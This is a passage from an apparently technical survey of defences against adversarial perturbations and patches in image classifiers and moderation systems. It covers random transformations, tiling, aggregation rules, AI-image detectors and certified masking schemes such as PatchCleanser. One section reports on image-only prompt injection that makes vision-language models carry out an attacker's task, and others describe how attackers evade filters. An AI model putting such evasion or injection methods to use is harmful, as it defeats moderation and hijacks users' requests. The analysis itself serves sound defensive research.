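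The secret must also be hard to guess. Because attackers can often approximate standard preprocessing, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes encrypting each file with a secret key before the classifier reads it. If a system inspected the same three secret cells in every picture, an attacker could find them with a few test uploads.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts per account, but an attacker with five accounts and one attempt on each has the same chance of success as an attacker with five attempts on one account. Penalties work better if the attacker loses something of value. If the attacker gains v by succeeding and loses L by getting caught, an attempt with a one-in-three chance of detection is worthwhile only when L is less than twice v. L is small if the attacker loses only an account that took a minute to open. Losing an established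 shop or a paid subscription may be enough to deter the attacker.

### Random transformations as a defence against perturbations

Researchers have used randomness for longer to defend against adversarial examples, where the attacker alters pixels that the classifier does receive. In two well-known proposals from 2018, Xie and colleagues resized the image at random and added random padding, and Guo and colleagues used random cropping among other methods. Both groups hoped to weaken perturbations tuned to exact pixel positions, as Luo and colleagues did with re-cropping.

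*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a random resizing defence that gives the picture a side length between 299 and 331 pixels and places it on a 331 × 331 canvas. All of the roughly 12,500 combinations of size and position contain the entire picture, so the defence hides no evidence from the classifier. The combinations resemble each other, since the size varies by at most 11% and the position by at most 32 pixels.

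Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assumed an attacker who knows the network, the defence and the range of possible draws, but not the draw that the system will make. They used expectation over transformation, the method behind Brown and colleagues' patch, and averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

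∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell to 0% for both defences, even though the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class for each picture.

These were two of nine defences from one 2018 conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. Seven of the nine appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

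Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, 2022) repeated the attacks with a single random draw per step and smaller or fewer steps, and found that the attacker often does not need to average over draws.

| Defence | Gradient computations with averaging | Success | Gradient computations without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99% |
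| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

An attack with hundreds of steps uses a new random draw at each step, so it averages over the draws anyway. Even when the defense rotated each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 gradient computations were enough to fool the network on every image, with or without averaging at each step. Averaging at each step made a difference only against much stronger randomness, such as heavy noise, where it raised the success rate of a targeted attack from 34.8% to 40.3% with 1,000 gradient computations.

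### Why stronger randomness does not solve the problem

A designer could respond by making the transformations more random. The network then makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, so the designer trains it on transformed pictures until its answers no longer depend on which transformation is drawn. But if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every transformation t, where f is the network and x is the picture, the transformations have no effect on an attack either. Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off between robustness and invariance in a simple model.

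In the model, each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier uses only the sign, and the attacker can shift the number by ε. The defence adds a random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Their formulas give the following results for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
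|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

In this example, the defended classifier never gives more correct answers under attack than the undefended one, as the middle column shows. The share of correct answers that survive the attack, in the last column, is higher with the defence until retraining and voting remove the benefit. But it is higher only because the random shift has already made many of the fragile answers wrong, so they no longer count. Attack success rate has the same weakness, since it leaves out images that the system got wrong before the attack. A test of a random defence should therefore always report accuracy as well.

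Experiments with real networks showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row, on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Training the network on transformed pictures raised its accuracy above 90%, but raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Heavy noise made targeted attacks almost impossible, but they became much more effective once the network had been trained to handle the noise.

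They suggest using randomness differently, by splitting a task into parts that can each support the right answer and that an attacker must defeat separately. Random regions could work this way if the evidence appears in several places. A forged document with errors on every page suits this approach better than a photograph with one small edit.

### How much protection comes from the randomness itself

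Lucas and colleagues also tested whether defences weaken when the random draw stays the same. Randomised smoothing with fixed noise was about as robust to a gradient attack as the random version once it averaged over five noisy copies. They attribute this robustness to combining several answers rather than to the attacker's uncertainty. The random filter for resizing, described earlier, similarly protects the system by giving all pixels equal weight on average.

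DiffPure, a harder case, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it was as robust as with random noise. The loss of 21 percentage points with one pattern is large, although Lucas and colleagues emphasise that this version keeps three-quarters of the robustness. The result with three patterns may also overstate the defence's robustness, because an attacker who knows the three patterns can easily average over them.

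Testing a random defence properly takes many draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends judging it by its average output over all draws, which is a deterministic function of the image, and notes that researchers typically sampled only 10 to 30 draws. If an altered image fools a system ten times in a row, the system might still classify it correctly on up to 26% of draws (at 95% confidence). That may not matter to an attacker who needs only one success, since even an image that works on 20% of draws gets through at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a study of published defences that failed, concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that was not designed around it.

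Randomness hinders attackers who can only query the system and have few queries available, because it makes their comparisons noisy, as Kiritani and Ono's random fixations did. However, a random transformation can also change the answer for an honest user, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out. A defense can instead alter only the reported scores and leave the label unchanged, but an attacker who resubmits a picture until it passes does not need the scores.

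More queries let the attacker average out the noise or identify the preprocessing, as Sitawarin and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues note that the operator can counter the second approach by changing the range of possible draws over time.

### Random views in vision-language models

Yang, Yang and colleagues tested five defences against images with faint changes that make a vision-language model carry out an attacker's task instead of answering the user's question. Three of the defences alter the image once, by random resizing and padding, rotation by up to 15 degrees, or JPEG compression. SmoothVLM makes five copies of the image, blacks out a random 20% of the pixels in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers.

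The fifth, DPS, takes three crops of the picture: one from the centre, one at random and one adapted to the content. The model answers the question for each crop. DPS then includes these answers in a prompt to reconsider, and the model gives its final answer based on the full picture. An attacker who wants to control the answers for the crops has to allow for one predictable region, one random region and one that depends on the image.

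The table gives attack success rates on pictures from two datasets, averaged over five open models. The attacker had full access to one model and no access to the other four.

| Defence | MSCOCO pictures | ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 90% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16% | 30% |
| Random rotation | 17% | 29% |
| JPEG compression | 9% | 18% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| DPS | 29% | 39% |

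Yang and colleagues say that random resizing and rotation gave limited protection, but these defences stopped most of the attacks that had worked without them. JPEG compression, which is not random, worked even better. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from disturbing the perturbation, as it did when Luo and colleagues re-cropped altered images.

DPS was the least reliable of the five. With MSCOCO pictures, the attack success rate ranged from 0% for BLIP-2 to 53% for the model that the attacker had full access to. With ImageNet pictures, it reached 72% for that model. This is probably because the final answer still depends on the full altered picture. The model receives the crops' answers only as text and has to give them more weight than what it detects in the picture. The test does not show how much the random crop contributed, because DPS always used all three crops.

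These results are probably too favourable to the defences. The attacker prepared the pictures for ordinary distortions but not for any particular defence, and the history of random resizing suggests that a tailored attack would do better. The percentages also correspond to 102 or 103 pictures per dataset, although the paper mentions 500, so small differences between defences mean little. The comparison also omits how often the defended models still answered ordinary questions correctly, which matters most for SmoothVLM because it hides a fifth of every copy.

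### A guarantee from random crops

Random crops can also provide a guarantee against adversarial patches. In *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) classify many random crops of an image separately and take a majority vote. A patch can change the classification only of crops that overlap it, and its size limits how many do.

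For square images, crops and patches, the limit is easy to calculate. An image with sides of W pixels has (W − s + 1)² possible crops with sides of s pixels, and a patch with sides of m pixels overlaps at most (m + s − 1)² of them. The share of crops that the patch can affect is therefore at most

q = (m + s − 1)² / (W − s + 1)².

In the worst case, the patch switches all of these votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2q. If the lead is more than 2q, no patch of this size can change the result, whatever it looks like and wherever the attacker puts it. The table applies this to a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image.

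| Side of crop | Share of the image in one crop | Crops the patch can affect | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 5.1% | 10.1 points |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 10.7% | 21.3 points |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 34.8% | 69.6 points |
| 96 pixels | 18.4% | 96.9% | impossible |

Small crops limit the patch's influence, but each one shows the classifier less of the image, so the correct class may not win the vote by a large enough margin. With crops of 96 pixels, nearly every crop can touch a patch near the centre, so the vote offers no guarantee.

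The argument holds for any patch pattern, so an attacker cannot get around it by using expectation over transformation. Lin and colleagues write that their method is particularly effective when the patch is rotated, stretched or otherwise distorted, as happens when someone places a printed patch in a real scene. They also report higher certified accuracy and faster classification than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

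A system that samples crops cannot be certain of the result, because a draw may include more affected crops than expected. With 100 crops of 32 pixels, the patch affects at most 10.7 on average, but it can affect more than 20 about 0.2% of the time. If the lead is only 40 votes, such a draw could change the answer, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would probably get at least one such draw. The operator can guard against this by requiring a larger lead, sampling more crops or fixing the sample.

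Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, avoid sampling uncertainty by counting every possible position of the inspected region. They certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against patches of 5 × 5 pixels (2.4% of the picture) and 13.9% of ImageNet images against patches of 42 × 42 pixels (3.5%).

A majority vote can miss small areas of forbidden material, which is a drawback for an operator who also wants to find hidden evidence. In the example with 32-pixel crops, a patch can affect at most 10.7% of the votes, and the same limit applies to forbidden material of the same size. Even if the classifier recognises the material in every crop that touches it, nearly nine-tenths of the votes will be "harmless".

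## Examining many regions and combining the results

A system that inspects only a few random regions will sometimes miss the evidence. Inspecting every part of the image avoids this, but it takes more classifier calls and produces many results that the system must combine into one.

### Ten crops, tiles and overlap

Ten-crop testing classifies the ten standard crops that Luo and colleagues tried (four corners, the centre and their mirror images) and usually averages the scores. If the software first shrinks a square image to 256 × 256 pixels and then takes 224 × 224 crops, the four corners cover the whole picture. Without shrinking, the crops cover only 13.7% of a 1792 × 1024 picture, compared with 2.7% for the centre crop alone. The mirror images use half of the classifier calls but add no new pixels. The positions are also fixed, so an attacker can still hide something between them.

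Tiling divides the image into a grid of windows and classifies each one. If the last window would extend past the edge, the software moves it back to overlap its neighbour. The same picture needs 8 × 5 = 40 windows. Every pixel now reaches the classifier, but an object on a seam is split between windows, and an attacker who knows the grid can place the object there.

Overlapping windows solve this problem. Let w be the side of a window, s the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows, and d the longer side of the object. In the worst case, the object starts one pixel before the next window does, which is s − 1 pixels into the current one. It fits into the current window only if s − 1 + d ≤ w, so

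overlap = w − s ≥ d − 1.

Neighbouring windows therefore have to overlap by about the size of the object. Covering a side of L pixels takes ⌈(L − w)/s⌉ + 1 windows. The table shows the results for a 1920 × 1080 frame and 224 × 224-pixel windows.

| Largest object certain to fit in one window | Distance between windows | Classifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 224 pixels | 9 × 5 = 45 |
| 32 pixels | 193 pixels | 10 × 6 = 60 |
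| 64 pixels | 161 pixels | 12 × 7 = 84 |
| 112 pixels | 113 pixels | 17 × 9 = 153 |
| 168 pixels | 57 pixels | 31 × 17 = 527 |

The number of calls rises steeply as the object approaches the size of the window. For larger objects, adding smaller copies of the picture takes fewer calls. In a half-size copy, a 224-pixel object measures 112 pixels, and 32 windows are enough. A quarter-size copy needs eight more windows and covers objects of up to 448 pixels, and one view of the whole frame covers anything larger. The total is 194 calls. The view of the whole frame also preserves context, such as the captions and watermarks that helped general-purpose models in *WildAIGC-Bench*.

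Designers choose the overlap to suit their objects. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) describes 512-pixel tiles with a 60% overlap, which keeps insects of up to about 300 pixels whole but takes roughly six times as many tiles as a plain grid. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone detector that must respond within 50 milliseconds in one of its zones. Nearly 95% of the drones in its data measure less than 100 × 100 pixels. By the formula above, a 1920 × 1080 frame would need eight 640-pixel windows to keep such drones whole, compared with six just to cover the frame.

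Covering every position does not help much if the network has learned to detect objects mainly in the middle. In their original data, 70% of the drones were in a narrow central area, so Belcaid and colleagues added training images with drones elsewhere.

### Tiling or a larger input

Tiling often looks more effective than it is because researchers compare it with a classifier that receives a heavily shrunken image. In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) compared it with object detectors trained on larger inputs, though they did not test any attacks. On drone photographs about 1,360 pixels wide, a single pass at 2,048 pixels beat a 1,280-pixel pass with added tiles by 1.8 to 3.1 points of average precision on the held-out test images. On aerial images several thousand pixels wide, where training a network on the full image needed too much memory, tiling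 scored 4.3 to 5.6 points higher.

Tiling performed better there only with a better way of combining the results. When a tile's edge cuts through an object, that tile may produce a box around a fragment and its neighbour a box around the whole object. The usual merging rule treats these as two objects if the boxes overlap too little. Becker and colleagues give each prediction less weight the closer it is to an inner edge of its tile, and make the tiles' weights add up to 1 at every point in the image. Replacing the merging step of SAHI, a widely used tiling method, raised precision on the aerial images by 2.3 to 4.0 points with the same network and tiles.

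Weighting pixels evenly also matters for security. When windows overlap by half, most pixels fall into four windows, but a pixel in the corner falls into only one. A plain average over the windows therefore gives evidence in the corner a quarter of the weight it would have in the middle, and an attacker can predict this.

### Averages, maximums and false alarms

Suppose one of ten crops contains forbidden material and scores 1, while the other nine score 0. The average is 0.1, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the picture through, even though the classifier detected the material with complete confidence. The attacker can lower the average further by surrounding the material with more harmless background.

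Taking the maximum keeps the score at 1, but it also keeps every false alarm. If each region of a harmless image has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the system examines n independent regions, it flags the image with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each of 36 regions has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean image is 30.4%. Requiring at least two alarms before flagging an image reduces the false-alarm rate to 5.0%, and requiring three reduces it to 0.6%, but the system then misses material that triggers only one region. Overlapping regions share pixels and tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower than the independent calculation gives.

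The operator can also raise the threshold for each region. To flag only 1% of harmless images, the operator has to reduce the false-positive rate per region to about 0.028%, or one in 3,600. The higher threshold also makes real evidence harder to detect. Suppose the scores of harmless regions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares the two rules on 36 regions, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless images.

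| Where the evidence is | Caught by the average | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One region, with its score raised by 3 | 3% | 33% |
| All 36 regions, with each score raised by 0.5 | 75% | 6% |

The better rule therefore depends on whether the evidence is concentrated or spread out. An operator who expects both kinds can use both rules and allow each one half of the permitted false alarms. In this example, the system would catch at least 26% of the concentrated cases and at least 66% of the spread-out cases. Using the maximum also means that anyone who can trigger a single region can get a harmless picture blocked.

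A second stage of review lets the system keep a low threshold in the first. A fast classifier flags suspicious regions, and a slower model or a person checks only those. If the second check wrongly confirms 1% of harmless regions, independently of the first, the share of harmless images flagged falls from 30.4% to 0.36%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because classifiers often wrongly flag the same regions. A million harmless uploads would also produce about 360,000 regions to review. If each stage detects 95% of the real material, the two together detect about 90%, and an attacker who evades the first stage avoids the second as well.

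A system can also learn how to combine the regions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, study AI-generated images with small, scattered defects. They assume that each defect shifts a patch's features by an amount μ in a random direction, so the shifts tend to cancel out in an average. Squaring each patch's features before averaging prevents this. If a share ρ of the patches have defects, the average of the squares rises by ρμ². The square of the average rises by only ρμ²/K for K patches, or 256 times less for 256 patches. Their detector learns a more flexible function than squaring and compares the results with those of real photographs. The calculation does not include an attacker, who can compute gradients through a learned combining step as easily as through the rest of a network.

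### Which crops suit detectors of AI-generated images

A program that generates a whole picture may leave traces nearly everywhere in it, so a detector does not have to examine every region. *TextureCrop* (Konstantinidou, Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2024) compared four ways of preparing high-resolution images for ten existing detectors. The paper's own method divides the picture into tiles, ranks them by how much their brightness varies and keeps the top ten. The table shows the average AUC over the ten detectors. Guessing gives an AUC of 50.

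| Preparation | Classifier calls | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing the whole picture | 1 | 59.2 |
| Centre crop | 1 | 68.0 |
| Ten-crop | 10 | 67.6 |
| Ten texture-rich crops | 10 | 74.1 |

Ten-crop testing covers up to five times as much of the picture as the centre crop, but on average it did no better. Choosing more informative regions improved the results without increasing the number of calls. Taking the average or median of the crops' scores worked better than taking the maximum or a majority vote, as the calculation above would suggest when the evidence is spread across the picture. The test pictures were entirely generated, so the result does not show that averaging would work on a photograph with one small edit.

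Other studies disagree about which regions are most informative. In *TextureCrop*, the ten tiles with the least texture gave an AUC 14.9 points lower than the ten with the most. *NS-Net* (2025) reports that patches with high and low variation provide complementary evidence. The best choice seems to depend on the traces the detector has learned to use. This fits the mixed results for texture crops in Konstantinidou and colleagues' comparison, described in the first section. The largest gain in that comparison was on Chameleon, a collection of realistic AI images from online art communities, where one detector's AUC rose from 63 to 84.

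Higher accuracy after cropping does not necessarily mean that a detector catches more fakes. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on 25 sets of images and reported accuracy separately for real and fake images.

| Detector | Real images, resized | Real images, cropped | Fake images, resized | Fake images, cropped |
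|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDetection | 73.3% | 76.9% | 71.5% | 56.1% |
| FreqNet | 65.9% | 84.6% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| NPR | 93.8% | 99.3% | 41.9% | 36.9% |
| DFFreq | 89.6% | 96.1% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| LaDeDa | 91.7% | 98.9% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 63.3% | 96.8% | 66.5% | 63.0% |

Cropping raised average accuracy on real images by 12.5 points and lowered it on fakes by 4.3. Li and colleagues suggest that real photographs resemble each other more than fakes from many generators do, and that cropping can remove signs of fakery near the border. The detectors' thresholds may also explain part of the difference. Average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, rose for every detector except CLIPDetection, so cropping seems to have made real and fake images easier to separate while shifting the scores towards "real". An operator who switches to cropping should reset the threshold, and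 could probably catch more fakes by allowing some of the false alarms that cropping removed.

### Patch-wise supervision

The combining rule also affects what a network learns. If training averages the patches' scores and then compares the average with the correct label, a few easy patches can hide failures on the rest. Suppose four patches of a fake image get scores of 10, −1, −1 and −1, where positive means "fake". The average is 1.75, which correctly indicates "fake", although three of the four scores are wrong.

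Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer*, compare every patch with the label separately and average only when the finished detector classifies an image. With qⱼ as the probability that patch j is synthetic, the training loss and the final score are

loss = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(qⱼ, y) and score = (1/m) · Σ qⱼ,

where y is the image's label, ℓ measures the error on one patch, and n and m are the numbers of patches in training and in use. The detector labels an image "AI-generated" if the score is at least 0.5.

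They trained detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on GenImage, a collection from eight generators.

| Network | Whole image | Patches, one loss per image | Patches, one loss per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.1% | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| Xception | 79.4% | 80.2% | 95.2% |
| Swin-T | 77.8% | 77.7% | 93.6% |

Cutting the image into patches made little difference until each patch had its own loss. When the researchers shrank the images before cutting them up, accuracy fell to about 85% for ResNet-50 and Xception, so much of the gain seems to depend on detail that shrinking removes.

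The size of these gains is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the ResNet-50 version that scored highest on the test images, and that they could not reconstruct how they had chosen most of the others. Choosing a version by its test score can inflate the result. In one such search, the best version of Xception scored 71.3% on Chameleon, while another saved version from the same training run scored 68.0%.

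With Xception, patches of 64 × 64 pixels gave the highest accuracy on GenImage, at 95.2%, compared with 94.3% for 32-pixel patches and 91.5% for 128-pixel patches. Adding patches helped most when there were few. On a second collection, accuracy rose from 87.3% with one patch to 92.5% with 16 and 93.0% with 64, then fell slightly to 92.7% with 128 or 256. Sixty-four 64-pixel patches cover at most 12.6% of a 1920 × 1080 frame, so the detector leaves most of a large picture unexamined, even though it works well on these collections.

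Ordinary processing weakens the traces. Halving the images' size reduced Swin-T's accuracy on the second collection from 93.4% to 86.8%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 80.7%. On Chameleon, a much harder set, even the version chosen for its score there caught only 37.6% of the fakes, while recognising 96.6% of the real images.

The method is also unsuitable for partly edited photographs, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from its scope. In training, every patch gets the label of the whole image, so an untouched patch of an edited photograph would count as fake. In use, averaging the patch scores hides small edits. Even if every edited patch scored 1 and every other patch 0, half of the examined patches would have to be edited for the average to reach the threshold.

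### Models that zoom in by themselves

Some vision-language models can inspect an image repeatedly, selecting one enlarged crop after another and choosing when to stop. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on 300 questions about crowded scenes such as streets, bookshelves and maps. In 297 of the questions, the detail needed for the answer fills at most 1% of the picture.

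The table shows how often a model requested at least one crop that contained the whole detail, and how often it answered correctly.

| Model | Correct without crops | Found the detail | Correct with crops | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 77.8% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 77.0% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 13.1% | 44.7% | 36.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.0% | 43.4% | 22.1% | 3.5 |
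| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 20.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

For comparison, the majority answer of three people was correct for 63% of the questions. All nine models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In at least 46% of all runs, GPT-5.4 received a crop containing the whole detail and still answered incorrectly. This lower bound comes from subtracting its correct answers from the runs in which it found the detail. When it found the detail, it usually did so within two or three crops and then requested about ten more. A crop counts as finding the detail if the detail lies inside it, even if the crop covers a quarter of the picture and the detail is still too small to read.

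Chen and colleagues checked whether the crops themselves caused the improvement by replacing them with other images.

| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| The whole picture, without a crop tool | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| The crops it requested | 56.0% | 31.2% |
| Black images in place of the crops | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Heavily blurred crops | 14.0% | 11.3% |
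| Random crops | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Random crops that exclude the detail | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The tool's benefit disappeared when black images replaced the crops, so the models were using what the crops contained. On V* Bench, an older test of visual search, all nine models answered 76% to 87% of questions correctly even with black images, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can search well. Random crops raised both models' accuracy by about nine points over having no tool, but this gain disappeared when the crops excluded the relevant detail. For GPT-5.4, random crops gave more than half the benefit of the crops it chose itself. Adding a few random or evenly spaced crops might therefore help a system that uses such a model.

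*VisualNeedle* tests whether a model can find a small detail, but not whether it can resist an attacker who hides one. Each question specifies what to look for, and the researchers made sure that a person who zooms in can recognise the answer. A moderation system often isn't told what to look for. An attacker can also choose material that looks unremarkable in the first view, add decoys that use up the model's crops, or alter the detail so that the model misreads it after finding it, none of which the benchmark tests. An operator who must not miss a region should examine all of them with overlapping windows, then use a model that zooms in by itself to check any flagged regions.

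## Finding and masking patches, with and without a guarantee

An operator can try to remove a patch before the classifier decides. Some programs search the picture for a patch and blur or repair whatever they find. They are fast, but any patch they miss keeps its full effect. Other programs mask each possible patch location in turn. They need many classifier calls, but for some pictures their designers can prove that no patch of a given size will change the answer.

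### Searching for the patch

The first search-based defences were soon broken. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) cites two, Digital Watermark and Local Gradient Smoothing, that other researchers defeated with patches designed against them. Newer defences use more sophisticated searches.

*Concept-Based Masking* looks for the patch in the classifier's internal activity. A tool called CRAFT splits this activity into "concepts", patterns that recur in pictures of the same class, and a second step ranks them by how strongly they affect the answer. For a new picture, the defence maps where the two highest-ranked concepts of the predicted class are active and blurs the top 5% of pixels in each map. A patch that changes the answer must affect it strongly, so it should show up in these maps.

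The test used a ResNet-50 network and Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table includes attacked pictures only if the patch had fooled the undefended network. Xiang and colleagues designed the second defence, which is explained below.

| Defence | Unaltered pictures | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
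| PatchCleanser with fewer masks | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |

The comparison puts PatchCleanser at a disadvantage. The researchers reduced its masks from six to three, apparently per side of the grid, so each mask has to be larger. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224 × 224 picture, each mask hides 18% of the picture instead of 8%.

The researchers tried no adaptive attack, which is the more serious gap. They acknowledge that a patch could manipulate the concepts themselves, but leave this to future work. This is a realistic worry, since earlier researchers made patches that stay dark on a heatmap. The defence also depends on patch size more than its description as "patch-agnostic" suggests. When it blurred only 1% or 2% of the pixels in each map, it corrected just 52% to 62% of the attacked pictures, so choosing how much to blur implicitly assumes a patch size.

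*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of finding patches designed for small devices such as cameras and robots. It cuts the picture into overlapping windows 50 pixels wide and measures how much information the pixels in each window give about those in neighbouring windows. Windows that contain a patch tend to have unusually high values. PatchBlock uses a standard outlier-detection method to pick the most unusual windows, then replaces each with a simplified version that keeps 85% to 90% of the original information.

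Brown and colleagues' patch cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.5% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock restored it to 68.7%. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, accuracy fell from 83.9% to zero and recovered to 77.9%. PatchBlock's search took 0.07 seconds per picture on a laptop's main processor and 0.32 seconds on a small embedded computer, and it can run while the graphics processor classifies other pictures.

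Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested only standard patches designed without it in mind. With a second kind of patch, the defended vision transformer scored 73% on two of the devices and 83% on the third. The method can't explain this gap, because the algorithm was the same on all three devices. Differences of a few points between PatchBlock and its competitors therefore mean little.

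Dutta and Zhang's patches, which blend into the picture, got past six defences that look for a patch and remove it. Nobody has reported testing these patches on the two newer programs, so the figures above describe only attackers who ignore the defence.

### Voting over every vertical band

Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing works without finding the patch. The classifier predicts a class from each possible narrow vertical band of the picture, with the rest blank, and the program counts each prediction as a vote.

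Suppose the picture is w pixels wide, each band s pixels and the patch m pixels. Bands that run off the right edge continue on the left, so there are w of them. If the patch begins at column a, it ends at column a + m − 1, and a band touches it only if the band starts somewhere from column a − s + 1 to column a + m − 1. That makes

m + s − 1 bands.

In an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 19-pixel bands. The other 174 bands are unchanged, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 100, so no patch of this size can overturn a lead of more than 100 votes.

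For example, if 150 bands vote "stop sign", 45 vote "speed limit" and 29 vote for other classes, the worst patch leaves "stop sign" ahead by 100 to 95. If the vote were 145 to 50, the same patch could reverse the result. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), a later defence that builds on this one, states the same condition with the lead as a share of all votes, which must exceed 2(m + s − 1)/w.

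The patch can be any height, because the argument covers any change within 32 neighbouring columns. A full-height strip of that width fills 14% of the picture.

Accuracy falls because a 19-pixel band shows the classifier only 8.5% of the picture. Xiang and colleagues give the original method a clean accuracy of 44.4% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 14.0% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. The method took 4.7 seconds per picture. Vision transformers work better when parts of the picture are missing. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three later versions that use them, with clean accuracies of 69% to 71% and certified accuracies of 38% to 41% for the same patch size.

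### PatchGuard and Minority Reports

PatchGuard, a 2020 defence by Xiang and Mittal, uses networks with small receptive fields, so each cell in the final grid depends on only a small square of the image. If the squares measure 17 × 17 pixels and start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 36 (6 × 6) of the grid's 676 (26 × 26) cells.

Because a few extreme scores can still determine an average, PatchGuard also looks for the group of neighbouring places with suspiciously strong evidence for a class and leaves it out. This takes only one pass through the network, about 44 milliseconds in Xiang and colleagues' comparison. But a network that can't combine distant parts of an object recognises objects less accurately. The best version reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch.

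Minority Reports, also from 2020, works with ordinary networks. It moves a mask across the picture, classifies the picture at each position, and arranges the predictions in a grid. When the mask covers the patch, the prediction changes back to what it would be without the patch, so a cluster of predictions that differ from the rest reveals an attack.

The program then raises an alarm but does not recover the right label. An attacker can exploit this by triggering the alarm every time. A moderation service could send such pictures to a person, but a driverless car has no person available to check them.

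### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser also moves a mask across the picture, but it adds a second round to decide which of the conflicting answers to trust. Wherever a permitted patch lies, at least one mask in PatchCleanser's set must cover it completely.

Along a side of n pixels, with k masks and a patch p pixels wide, the distance s between masks and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

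For a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per side, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64 pixels. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts anywhere from 0 to 32 fits inside the first mask, one that starts from 33 to 65 fits inside the second, and so on. Using the same positions vertically gives 36 square masks, each hiding 8.2% of the picture.

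The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, note the most common answer. Take each mask that gave a different answer, keep it in place, and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the most common answer from the first step.

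In the second step, adding another mask should rarely change the label if the first mask already covers the patch, because the remaining image is harmless. If the first mask leaves the patch visible, the label is unstable because one of the second masks will cover the patch.

### Why two masks are enough for a proof

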